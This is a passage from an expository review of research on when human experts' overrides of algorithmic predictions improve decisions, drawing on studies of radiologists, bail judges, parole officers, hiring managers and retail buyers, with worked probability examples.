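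The estimate is on the high side because it counts every intervention of a kind that passed. A kind of intervention can also pass even if the advice made no difference. For example, students who plan to return are more likely to ask for a timetable, so recommending one would predict their return anyway. Three of the five kinds, including warnings about slow progress towards a degree, were associated with worse results. Advisers may have recognised trouble that wasn't in the records, or the interventions may have done harm.

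Schechtman and colleagues didn't have the software's original risk scores, so they matched students on facts recorded at enrolment, such as school grades and test scores. An adviser who reacted to a bad mark from the previous term would therefore pass their test for expert knowledge, even though software could easily use that mark. The statistical evidence is also borderline, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests, and no first-year intervention predicted results after four years.

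The advisers' written comments are better evidence that they had private information. The advisers mention family circumstances, money problems and career plans, and often connect these to their advice. It remains uncertain how much this knowledge improved students' results.

### Combining two opinions

An expert with private information also has to combine it correctly with the algorithm's output. Suppose half of all patients with a certain symptom have a disease. For one patient, the algorithm predicts a 75 per cent chance of disease, while the expert's own reading suggests 25 per cent.

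If the algorithm and the expert use independent evidence, their odds multiply. The algorithm's 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1 and the expert's 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3, so the combined odds are 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. This might be right if the algorithm has analysed a scan and the expert has examined the patient. If both have used the same scan, and the expert's reading adds nothing to the algorithm's, the estimate stays at 75 per cent.

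Overlap between the expert's evidence and the algorithm's also matters when their predictions agree. Two independent predictions of 75 per cent combine to odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the expert has no evidence beyond what the algorithm used, the probability is still 75 per cent, and an expert who raises it to 90 has counted the same evidence twice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued as a working paper in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the patient's X-ray, and sometimes also the AI's prediction, the clinical history, or both. The AI, an academic model from 2019, predicted chest conditions from X-rays alone, so it did not have the clinical history.

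The patient's history was private information because the AI had no access to it. A shadow on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, for example, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The benchmark for accuracy was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions added something. Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

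The AI's average effect on radiologists' accuracy was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. Seeing more evidence would not, on average, make someone less accurate if they combined it correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. They fitted a model to the radiologists' log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the odds they gave for a condition:

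final log-odds = 0.88 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

An ideal reasoner would first remove from the AI's evidence whatever their own reading had already covered, then give both terms a weight of 1. The first error is the low weight of 0.26. In the example of 75 and 25 per cent, the model predicts a final estimate of 34 per cent, which is too low whether the evidence is independent or overlaps completely.

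The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as fresh evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. Suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 per cent, and the AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 30 per cent. If the AI adds nothing, the estimate should stay at 30. But 30 per cent is well above the usual 10, so a radiologist who takes the prediction as fresh evidence will raise the estimate. Giving both full weight would raise it to 62 per cent, and the fitted weights raise it to about 40.

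Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore make their estimate for this patient worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can make decisions worse than having no AI, which giving the AI too little weight cannot do by itself. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero, which doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability makes radiologists revise only upwards. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors.

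### The same weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people tend to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they have private information. According to Schechtman and colleagues, people therefore rely on the algorithm too much when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when they are not.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas in each of two weeks. In the first week, the manager knows about a local festival that the algorithm has no record of, and correctly predicts 160. In the second, the manager predicts 120 on a hunch, but the shop sells 100. A manager who always averaged the two forecasts would predict 130 and then 110, missing by 30 and 10. The right weight on the algorithm's forecast was 0 in the first week and 1 in the second. Because those average to 0.5, the manager's weight of 0.5 would look ideal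 overall, even though it was wrong in both weeks.

The radiologists may have done something similar. Seeing the clinical history did not detectably change how far they moved towards the AI's prediction, though the history may have been too minor to make much difference.

A statistical model can set the weight instead. In the 2022 version of *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki and colleagues estimated that their combined "centaur" model could reduce readmissions after organ transplants by 26.4 per cent. That figure is a projection from the model's accuracy, not the result of a trial.

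People can also underuse an algorithm for different reasons. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology study, told Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* that the radiologists responded appropriately to their own readings but neglected the AI. Overconfidence was the main problem in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, where people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. Radiologists might benefit from seeing the AI's track record, whereas the fact-checkers needed to see their own track record.

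Other studies also suggest that knowing one's own ability matters. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which also finds that people give AI advice too little weight, describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which people of equal ability benefited differently from AI help, depending on how accurately they judged that ability. Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar result for their radiologists, whose experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit.

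### Do models that read text and images leave experts less to add?

Most of these algorithms used a short list of coded facts or a single image. Language models can now read much of the rest of a file, so some information that only the expert used to have is now available to an algorithm too. For example, the admissions models in the first section lacked the letters of recommendation, but a language model could read them. Lee and colleagues report that Virginia Tech has announced a process in which an AI-supported system scores essays alongside human readers.

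Some of the remaining gap is due more to the model's lack of access to information than to its lack of ability. Agarwal and colleagues explain that clinical histories are hard to collect for training because someone has to check the text by hand to protect patients' privacy. If developers solve that problem, a model could use the histories that made the radiologists more accurate.

Experts will probably keep their advantage longer where nobody has written the information down. An emergency doctor can ask whether a bleeding patient takes blood thinners, which may not be on record if the patient has rarely seen a doctor. Software could take the student's difficulty with walking into account only after the adviser had noted it. A model that reads such notes still depends on someone having asked the right question.

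An expert's advantage in reading images is less likely to last. Alur, Raghavan and Shah also reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at photographs of groups and guessed whether each group had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm that used 33 coded features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best group of human guessers. The human guesses still added information to the algorithm's predictions, perhaps because people could see expressions or postures that the features left out. A model that analysed the photographs directly might have picked up the same signs. Likewise, a newer X-ray model might tell apart some of the patients whom the eight competition programs could not.

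The 2025 and 2026 studies don't show how much private information experts still have. The 2026 radiology paper still uses the 2019 model, and the Georgia State trial used a conventional risk predictor. A direct test would apply Alur's method twice to the same experts, first giving the algorithm only the coded facts, then adding the notes and images. If the experts' judgments helped predict outcomes in the first test but not the second, their advantage would have come from material that a model could read. Moehring told Krass that generative AI is harder to study because there is no natural benchmark for how people should combine its output with their own information.

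Models that read more of the file also overlap more with the expert. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error of a person who ignores the overlap:

error = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

Here *p*, *h* and *a* measure the precision of prior knowledge, the expert's information and the AI's information, and λ measures the overlap, with 0 meaning none. The AI's error when it works alone is 1/(*p* + *a*).

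If *p* is 1, *h* is 2 and *a* is 4, the AI alone has an error of 0.20. An expert who uses the AI has an error of 0.14 when there is no overlap, but loses this advantage once the overlap λ reaches 0.35. If the AI's precision *a* doubles to 8, the AI's error falls to 0.11 and an overlap of 0.15 eliminates that advantage. The formula assumes that the expert makes no other mistake, such as giving the AI too little weight.

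A radiologist is right to adjust an AI's recommendation for a patient's cough when the AI was given only the X-ray. If the AI was also given the clinical history, the same adjustment counts the cough twice, so the radiologist needs to know which parts of the file the AI used.

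## Do overrides of criminal risk scores improve decisions?

Bail decisions suit this question better than most expert work. The judge has the narrow task of predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. Court records later show whether released defendants did either, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and researchers could not tell good overrides from bad ones until they found ways around it.

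### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 per cent. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released. Nine of those 70 missed court or were arrested again. The judge detained the other ten, so their outcomes are unknown. The algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 11 per cent (9 of 80), if all ten would have behaved, to 24 per cent (19 of 80), if none would have. The judge's rate could therefore be better or worse than the algorithm's.

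The ten may have been riskier than their scores suggest, because the judge may have detained them based on information the algorithm didn't have, such as a threat to a witness. In a simulation for Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

Differences in strictness can also distort comparisons between judges and algorithms. A second judge who releases only 50 of the 100 might have a misconduct rate of 8 per cent simply because she released only the safest people. Comparing her rate with that of an algorithm that releases 80 would make her look like a better forecaster than she is. A fair comparison has to hold the number of releases fixed.

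### How to estimate the missing outcomes

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, deal with both problems. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and gives the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16 per cent of cases, and release otherwise.

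Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. They overrode 18 per cent overall. Defendants who couldn't pay their bail counted as detained. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes. The study therefore can't show whether judges learn anything useful from a defendant's manner in court. Their private information came mostly from parts of the report that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

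The estimate of the missing outcomes relies on differences in leniency between judges. Judges worked in rotation, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced, once the researchers allowed for the shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released about 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent have a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent have a rate of 15.5 per cent. A straight line through those points gives 15 per cent for a judge who released everyone. That judge would have no missing outcomes, so 15 per cent is the estimate for all defendants, including those real judges detained.

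Angelova and colleagues repeated this estimate for the defendants at or below each score. The algorithm would release these same defendants if its cut-off were set at that score, so each estimate is also the algorithm's misconduct rate at one release rate. They could then compare every judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. A judge who detained more people than the algorithm recommended, but followed its ranking to choose them, would have the same misconduct rate as that comparison algorithm. Only judges who ranked defendants differently could do better or worse.

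The method needs three assumptions:

- Within a shift, the judges saw comparable defendants.
- The line continues to a release rate of 100 per cent. This is a small step for defendants with low scores, because at least one judge generally released all of them, and a larger one for the whole population.
- Judges try to release the people they think least likely to misbehave. The law in this city requires it, and tells them not to consider anything else.

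The method doesn't require the judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct, although some earlier methods in effect did. Without the leniency comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

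By the main estimate, 90 per cent of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm at the same release rate, and 10 per cent had a lower one. The version that Angelova and colleagues later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same percentages. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent of its usual level. 95 per cent of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model, which they never saw.

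These shares are estimates that allow for luck, and the records are too noisy to say reliably whether a particular judge beats the algorithm. The standard error on the 90 per cent is about 6 points, so the share of judges who do could be as low as zero or as high as a fifth. Still, the differences between judges were not all luck. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

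The most surprising claim, that 69 per cent of judges did worse than someone who released the same number of defendants at random, deserves more caution. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, and the estimate for all defendants is 14.7 per cent. Because judges released 83 per cent of defendants, the detained 17 per cent would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent, which would mean that judges as a group were jailing the safer people. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the detained defendants' rate could be as high as 20 per cent. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because it relies more on low-scoring defendants, and judges released nearly all of them.

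Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also more likely to be fairer than it. Angelova and colleagues measured fairness as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and about a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm. The less accurate judges therefore weren't sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

### What the better judges did differently

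To look for reasons, the researchers split the judges in two. The better group contains every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm, which is a generous definition. As a group these judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the rest raised it by 3.5. (The averages imply that the better group heard about a fifth of the cases.)

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political party, gender, race, a law degree and prior work as a prosecutor didn't predict who was in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but with so many traits tested on 62 people, this difference could be due to chance.

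The best evidence that private information mattered comes from a model of the judges. Angelova and colleagues trained one program to predict the better judges' release decisions and another to predict the other judges' decisions, both from the facts that the algorithm used. The programs captured each group's habits but not its exceptions, and their predicted decisions had almost the same misconduct rates. The better judges did better than the program that imitated them, and the others did worse than theirs. Whatever made the judges depart from their habits therefore improved the better group's decisions and worsened the other group's.

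The weaker and better judges responded differently to some of the facts in the reports. The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor noted by a court officer, although those facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, and the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

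The weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or drug or alcohol treatment. If supervision and treatment themselves prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage comes from these orders rather than from knowing whom to release.

Angelova and colleagues also tested how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on release awaiting trial. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, then returned to normal. The fall was mostly among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white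 defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The misconduct rate among those released hardly changed, so the extra detentions don't seem to have been well chosen.

After such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points and the better judges' rose by 0.2. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. It fits an earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in which judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor and to treat low-risk ones as dangerous when it was serious. The current charge is the most conspicuous fact in the file, and judges seem to have given it too much weight.

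Public attention can also change overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon after. Misconduct by defendants changed little. Judges learn nothing about a defendant from an election, so the most likely cause is the fear of blame described earlier.

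### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues compared an algorithm acting alone with judges who all saw a score, so their study couldn't test whether seeing the score helps. That requires withholding the score in some cases, as researchers did in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score mentioned earlier. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release on a promise to return.

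Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. A coin flip, in effect, decided whether the judge saw the assessment. The researchers could calculate it for every case, seen or not:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
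| Judge departed from "cash bail" | 57% | 48% |
| Judge departed from "signature bond" | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |

The 70 per cent agreement rate given earlier for judges in this trial, from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, is for judges who had not seen the score. Those who saw it overrode it in 24.5 per cent of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 points. If seeing the score never led a judge to depart from the recommendation, it changed the decision in about a fifth of the cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

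Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomising whether judges see the score still allows a comparison, because it makes the two groups of defendants similar on average. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants in each group would behave on a signature bond. If judges without the score give signature bonds to 60 of those 70, they set cash bail needlessly for the other 10. If judges with the score give them to 62, they set it needlessly for 8. Researchers can calculate the difference of 2 without knowing the total of 70, because the difference is the same whatever the total is.

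Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges imposed cash bail needlessly, how often they gave signature bonds to people who then misbehaved, or the combined rate of these errors. Nor did it clearly help judges choose which recommendations to override. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated risky.

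Recommendations can have larger effects elsewhere. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, but the records allow a rough comparison. In most disagreements, the score recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. The outcome is missing for the other disagreements, in which the score recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail. The researchers therefore calculated the comparison under the best and worst assumptions about those cases. Either way, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. It would not have been significantly better at identifying people who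 went on to misbehave.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judges and made more mistakes. This result is weak evidence about newer models, or about one trained on bail outcomes, because Llama 3 had only a dozen recorded facts and general instructions to weigh the risks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

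The algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but Dane County's algorithm did worse than its judges. Differences between the scores or the judges may explain some of this, but the studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's cut-off so that it released as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, which called for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while judges set it in about 25 per cent.

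A rule that requires cash bail more often will nearly always impose it on more defendants who don't need it. This matters most for violent crime, which only about 5 per cent of the defendants went on to commit. If requiring bail needlessly and failing to require it from someone who then commits a violent crime count as equally bad errors, a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong in roughly 5 per cent of cases, and any stricter rule would probably be wrong more often. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence that the recommendations were too severe by that standard. It doesn't show that judges are better than the score at telling risky defendants from safe ones, because the same score with a more lenient cut-off might have done as well as the judges or better.

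The two results are compatible. Judges may do some good by overriding a cut-off that is too strict, but still make exceptions for the wrong people. A court could loosen such a cut-off instead of relying on judges to override it case by case.

### Officers who raise the risk level

Other court and prison staff override risk scores too. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to ask for detention. They noted aggravating factors in about 10 per cent of cases, most often that the defendant seemed to threaten the community. One report listed a threat to a victim or witness, signs of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant was already on release for similar charges. According to Angelova and colleagues, such factors predicted misconduct, so the officers were adding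 information that the algorithm lacked and that the weaker judges used too little.

Prison staff in Catalonia override RisCanvi risk scores so rarely that their overrides can't change the share of correct assessments by more than 3.2 percentage points.

Parole is different because the officer's decision changes how closely someone is supervised. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parolees whose risk scores put them near the boundary between two supervision levels, and used the random assignment of officers to isolate the effect of overrides. Reoffending consistently fell when officers chose a higher supervision level than the algorithm recommended.

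That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the officers predicted risk better than the score. Suppose the score gives 100 parolees a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, and closer supervision prevents a quarter of all offences. If an officer correctly judges their true risk to be 40 per cent and raises their supervision level, 30 of them will reoffend. The score will look accurate and the override unnecessary, although it prevented ten offences. If the officer had no extra insight and the true risk was 30 per cent, between 22 and 23 will reoffend. The override will have reduced crime, but closer supervision of any other 100 parolees with the same score would have done the same.

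Measures of predictive accuracy will therefore tend to undervalue upward overrides that work, and reoffending rates will reflect the effect of supervision itself as well as how well officers choose whom to supervise. To test officers' choices, a parole agency could assign closer supervision to some parolees at random and see whether it prevents fewer offences among them than among those officers pick.

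### Aims other than preventing misconduct

A judge who prevents less misconduct than an algorithm would may have been pursuing a different goal, as the sentencing judges in Virginia seem to have been. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem. The problem is less serious in bail than in sentencing, because the law usually gives bail judges a narrower aim. But they may care more about violence than about missed hearings, or quietly pursue aims that the law excludes.

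Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison counting only missed court dates, then only new crimes, then only violent ones. Most judges did worse than the algorithm each time. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse. They also split defendants by race, age, education and severity of charge, in case judges were deliberately lenient towards one group. In each group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

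In Dane County, the result depends more on how bad each error is judged to be. For violent crime, judges did clearly better than the score alone only if one needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed violent offence. Many people would say that a violent offence is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary bail payment, and under that weighting neither the judges nor the score did clearly better. For missed court dates, judges did clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The score alone was never clearly better than the judges, even when the researchers weighted one error a hundred times as heavily as the other.

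This reply works only for aims that the records can measure. If a judge releases a man because he alone looks after a sick parent, reweighting arrests and missed hearings will not credit the judge for that. Rambachan's study, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, makes weaker assumptions about what judges want and reaches a weaker conclusion. At least 20 per cent of the judges in another set of bail data made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with a model's where those errors occurred improved the results, but whether to replace every decision depended on what the court valued.

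The choice of weights also affects how many people a court should release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, who would gain about $58 million in earnings and benefits. The misconduct rate would fall slightly, but because more people would be free, the number who misbehave would rise by about 170 a year on the study's central estimate, or one for every 11 or 12 additional people released. The detained defendants' risk is uncertain, so the true figure could be as high as one in five.

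## When do overrides help in other kinds of work?

Employers have the same gap in their records as courts do. A firm learns how long the people it hired stay, but not how long the people it turned away would have stayed. Retailers can close the gap with experiments that follow a buyer's decision in some shops and the algorithm's in others, then compare the profits. In these experiments, experts' overrides have made money on some products and lost it on others.

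### Hiring against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, reasoning, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers had related to their later performance. About half were green and a fifth were red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the colour, but let them hire whomever they preferred.

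The firms badly needed people who would stay. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and the first several weeks of that were paid training. The ratings helped predict who would stay. Among those who left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. After allowing for differences between places and periods, the researchers found that new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer when a location adopted the test.

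An override here, which Hoffman and colleagues call an exception, means hiring a yellow applicant while a green one is passed over, or a red one while a yellow or green is. The researchers counted every pair of a hired applicant and a higher-rated one passed over, then divided the total by the largest number the manager could have produced. For example, suppose a manager has five green and five yellow applicants and hires one of each. The yellow hire was chosen ahead of four greens, so there are 4 pairs. Hiring two yellows would have produced the maximum of 10, so the exception rate is 40 per cent.

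The average exception rate was 22 per cent, but it varied a good deal between managers at the same location. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points), their hires stayed for about 6 per cent less time, even though the mix of applicants was similar. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test. Hires stayed about 25 per cent longer at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9 per cent longer at one with a rate one standard deviation above average.

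If managers had overridden the test only when they had useful information it didn't capture, those who overrode it most would have been the best informed, and their hires should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues therefore conclude that many overrides came from bias or mistaken beliefs, such as overconfidence in an interview. Some managers may also have had useful private information, but not enough to make up for the mistakes.

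A comparison of individual applicants supports the same conclusion. Some applicants whom a manager passed over started work in a later month, so their length of stay is known. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicant hired first. Those passed over for a yellow applicant stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference that could be chance. But all the greens in this comparison were eventually hired, and those who never were might have done worse.

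The researchers could not see job offers either, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had turned the job down would look like one who had overridden the test. The result held, however, in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as hires, where this should happen less often. Managers also don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

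Frequent overriders did worse than occasional ones at these firms, but this doesn't show that the firms should have banned exceptions, since some managers may have made good ones. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They cite research in which reviewers of scientific proposals added information that wasn't in CVs and other numerical measures.

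### New car parts and old ones

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides directly at an American car parts retailer. Choosing what to stock is hard because a car has about 30,000 parts, few of them fit other models, and a customer whose car has broken down won't wait for an order. The retailer built a tool to forecast demand for each part at each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and to flag slow sellers for removal. The retailer's buyers overrode more than half of these flags and kept the parts in stock.

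George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that, for a year, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The random selection solves the problem of selective labels, because the retailer could see what happened both when it kept a disputed part and when it removed one. The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77 per cent less profitable than those that followed the tool.

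The buyers' overrides lost money overall, but they raised profit by more than 23 per cent on parts that were new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining parts, which make up the vast majority of the range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that suppliers give buyers private information that the tool can't obtain. While a car is under warranty, dealerships repair it with parts they get straight from the manufacturers, so a manufacturer such as Bosch knows which parts are selling before independent retailers see much demand for them. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers often talk to suppliers about this. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't record which buyers had spoken to a supplier. A new part also has no sales history, so the tool may have forecast demand for it so poorly that a buyer with only general experience of the trade could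 do better.

IESE Insight describes research by Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro on clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, where an algorithm recommended markdowns and managers could override them. In a pilot, managers who followed the recommendations increased clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent. By the time clothes reach clearance, the algorithm has a season of sales to learn from, and managers may have little information to add.

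Buyers don't seem to know where their information is valuable. It is most valuable on new products, but a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole suggests that buyers override only slightly more often on those than on older ones. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports their results for one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode a model's stocking recommendations 48 per cent of the time. The odds of an override were 10 per cent higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one. If the override rate for five-year-old parts were 48 per cent, the rate for new parts would be about 50 per cent.

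Choi and colleagues classed 53 per cent of the final decisions as right. In another 38 per cent, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10 per cent they failed to override it when they might have improved on it. These figures imply that only about 10 of every 48 overrides were corrective, and that the model alone would have been right about four times in five. Choi and colleagues give a more positive account, stressing that managers added value when a part was new or its demand was volatile, which may well be true of those cases.

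Some of the bad overrides came from pressure rather than poor judgment. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. The managers said that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7 per cent of the time for company stores and 37 per cent of the time for independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold.

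### Letting merchants change the forecast

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report a better result from a later experiment with a chain that sells spare parts. Merchants could change the demand forecast that the inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Profit was on average 4.92 per cent higher than when the algorithm ran without their input.

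An adjustment can make a forecast worse even when the person making it has useful information. Suppose the software is always 10 units out, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A merchant who moves the forecast by 10 units gets it exactly right if the direction is correct, and ends up 20 units out if the direction is wrong. The study measured accuracy by squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. The software's squared error is 100 every time, while the merchant's is either 0 or 400. The merchant therefore has to choose the right direction more than three times in four to improve the forecasts. Moving by 5 units instead of 10 lowers the requirement to more than five times in eight.

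In general, if *e* is the software's error and *m* is the merchant's change, the variance of the final error is

var(*e* + *m*) = var(*e*) + var(*m*) + 2cov(*e*, *m*)

The change, *m*, adds its own variance, so it reduces the error only if it tends to run opposite to the software's mistake, with a covariance between the two below −½var(*m*). Kesavan and colleagues report in their web appendix that the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, while the covariance term took away about 4,130. The forecasts improved by the difference, so the merchants must have known something useful about where the software was wrong.

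That knowledge was concentrated in a few products. For parts new to the market, the merchants' changes cut the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35 (after scaling for the number of stores). For established parts, which were 97 per cent of the range, the error stayed at about 2.25. The gain in profit depended more on how much a part earned. The 10 per cent of parts with the highest gross margins in the previous year accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. The top 30 per cent accounted for 107 per cent, because changes to some less lucrative parts lost money.

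Yet the merchants changed the forecasts of about 80 per cent of established parts, regardless of margin. If they had reviewed only the top 30 per cent, the chain would have made slightly more money and the merchants would have had far less work. This is a projection from the same data, and the pattern might differ in a new season.

It isn't clear why merchants lost money in one experiment and made it in the other. In the earlier experiment, every override kept a part that the tool recommended removing, so an optimistic merchant would make mistakes in the same direction each time. In the later one, merchants could move a forecast up or down, and their changes averaged close to zero. The algorithm also still calculated the stock from the revised forecast, whereas the earlier overrides replaced its decision. Neither experiment varied these features separately.

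### Sales forecasters and weather forecasters

Optimism also seems to be the problem with many sales forecasts. A manufacturer typically uses a simple formula to forecast each product's sales from its past sales, and a planner then adjusts the forecast for exceptional circumstances that the formula doesn't account for. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes this as the most common routine in supply-chain companies. Planners ought to do well at it, because they have private information and the formula is crude.

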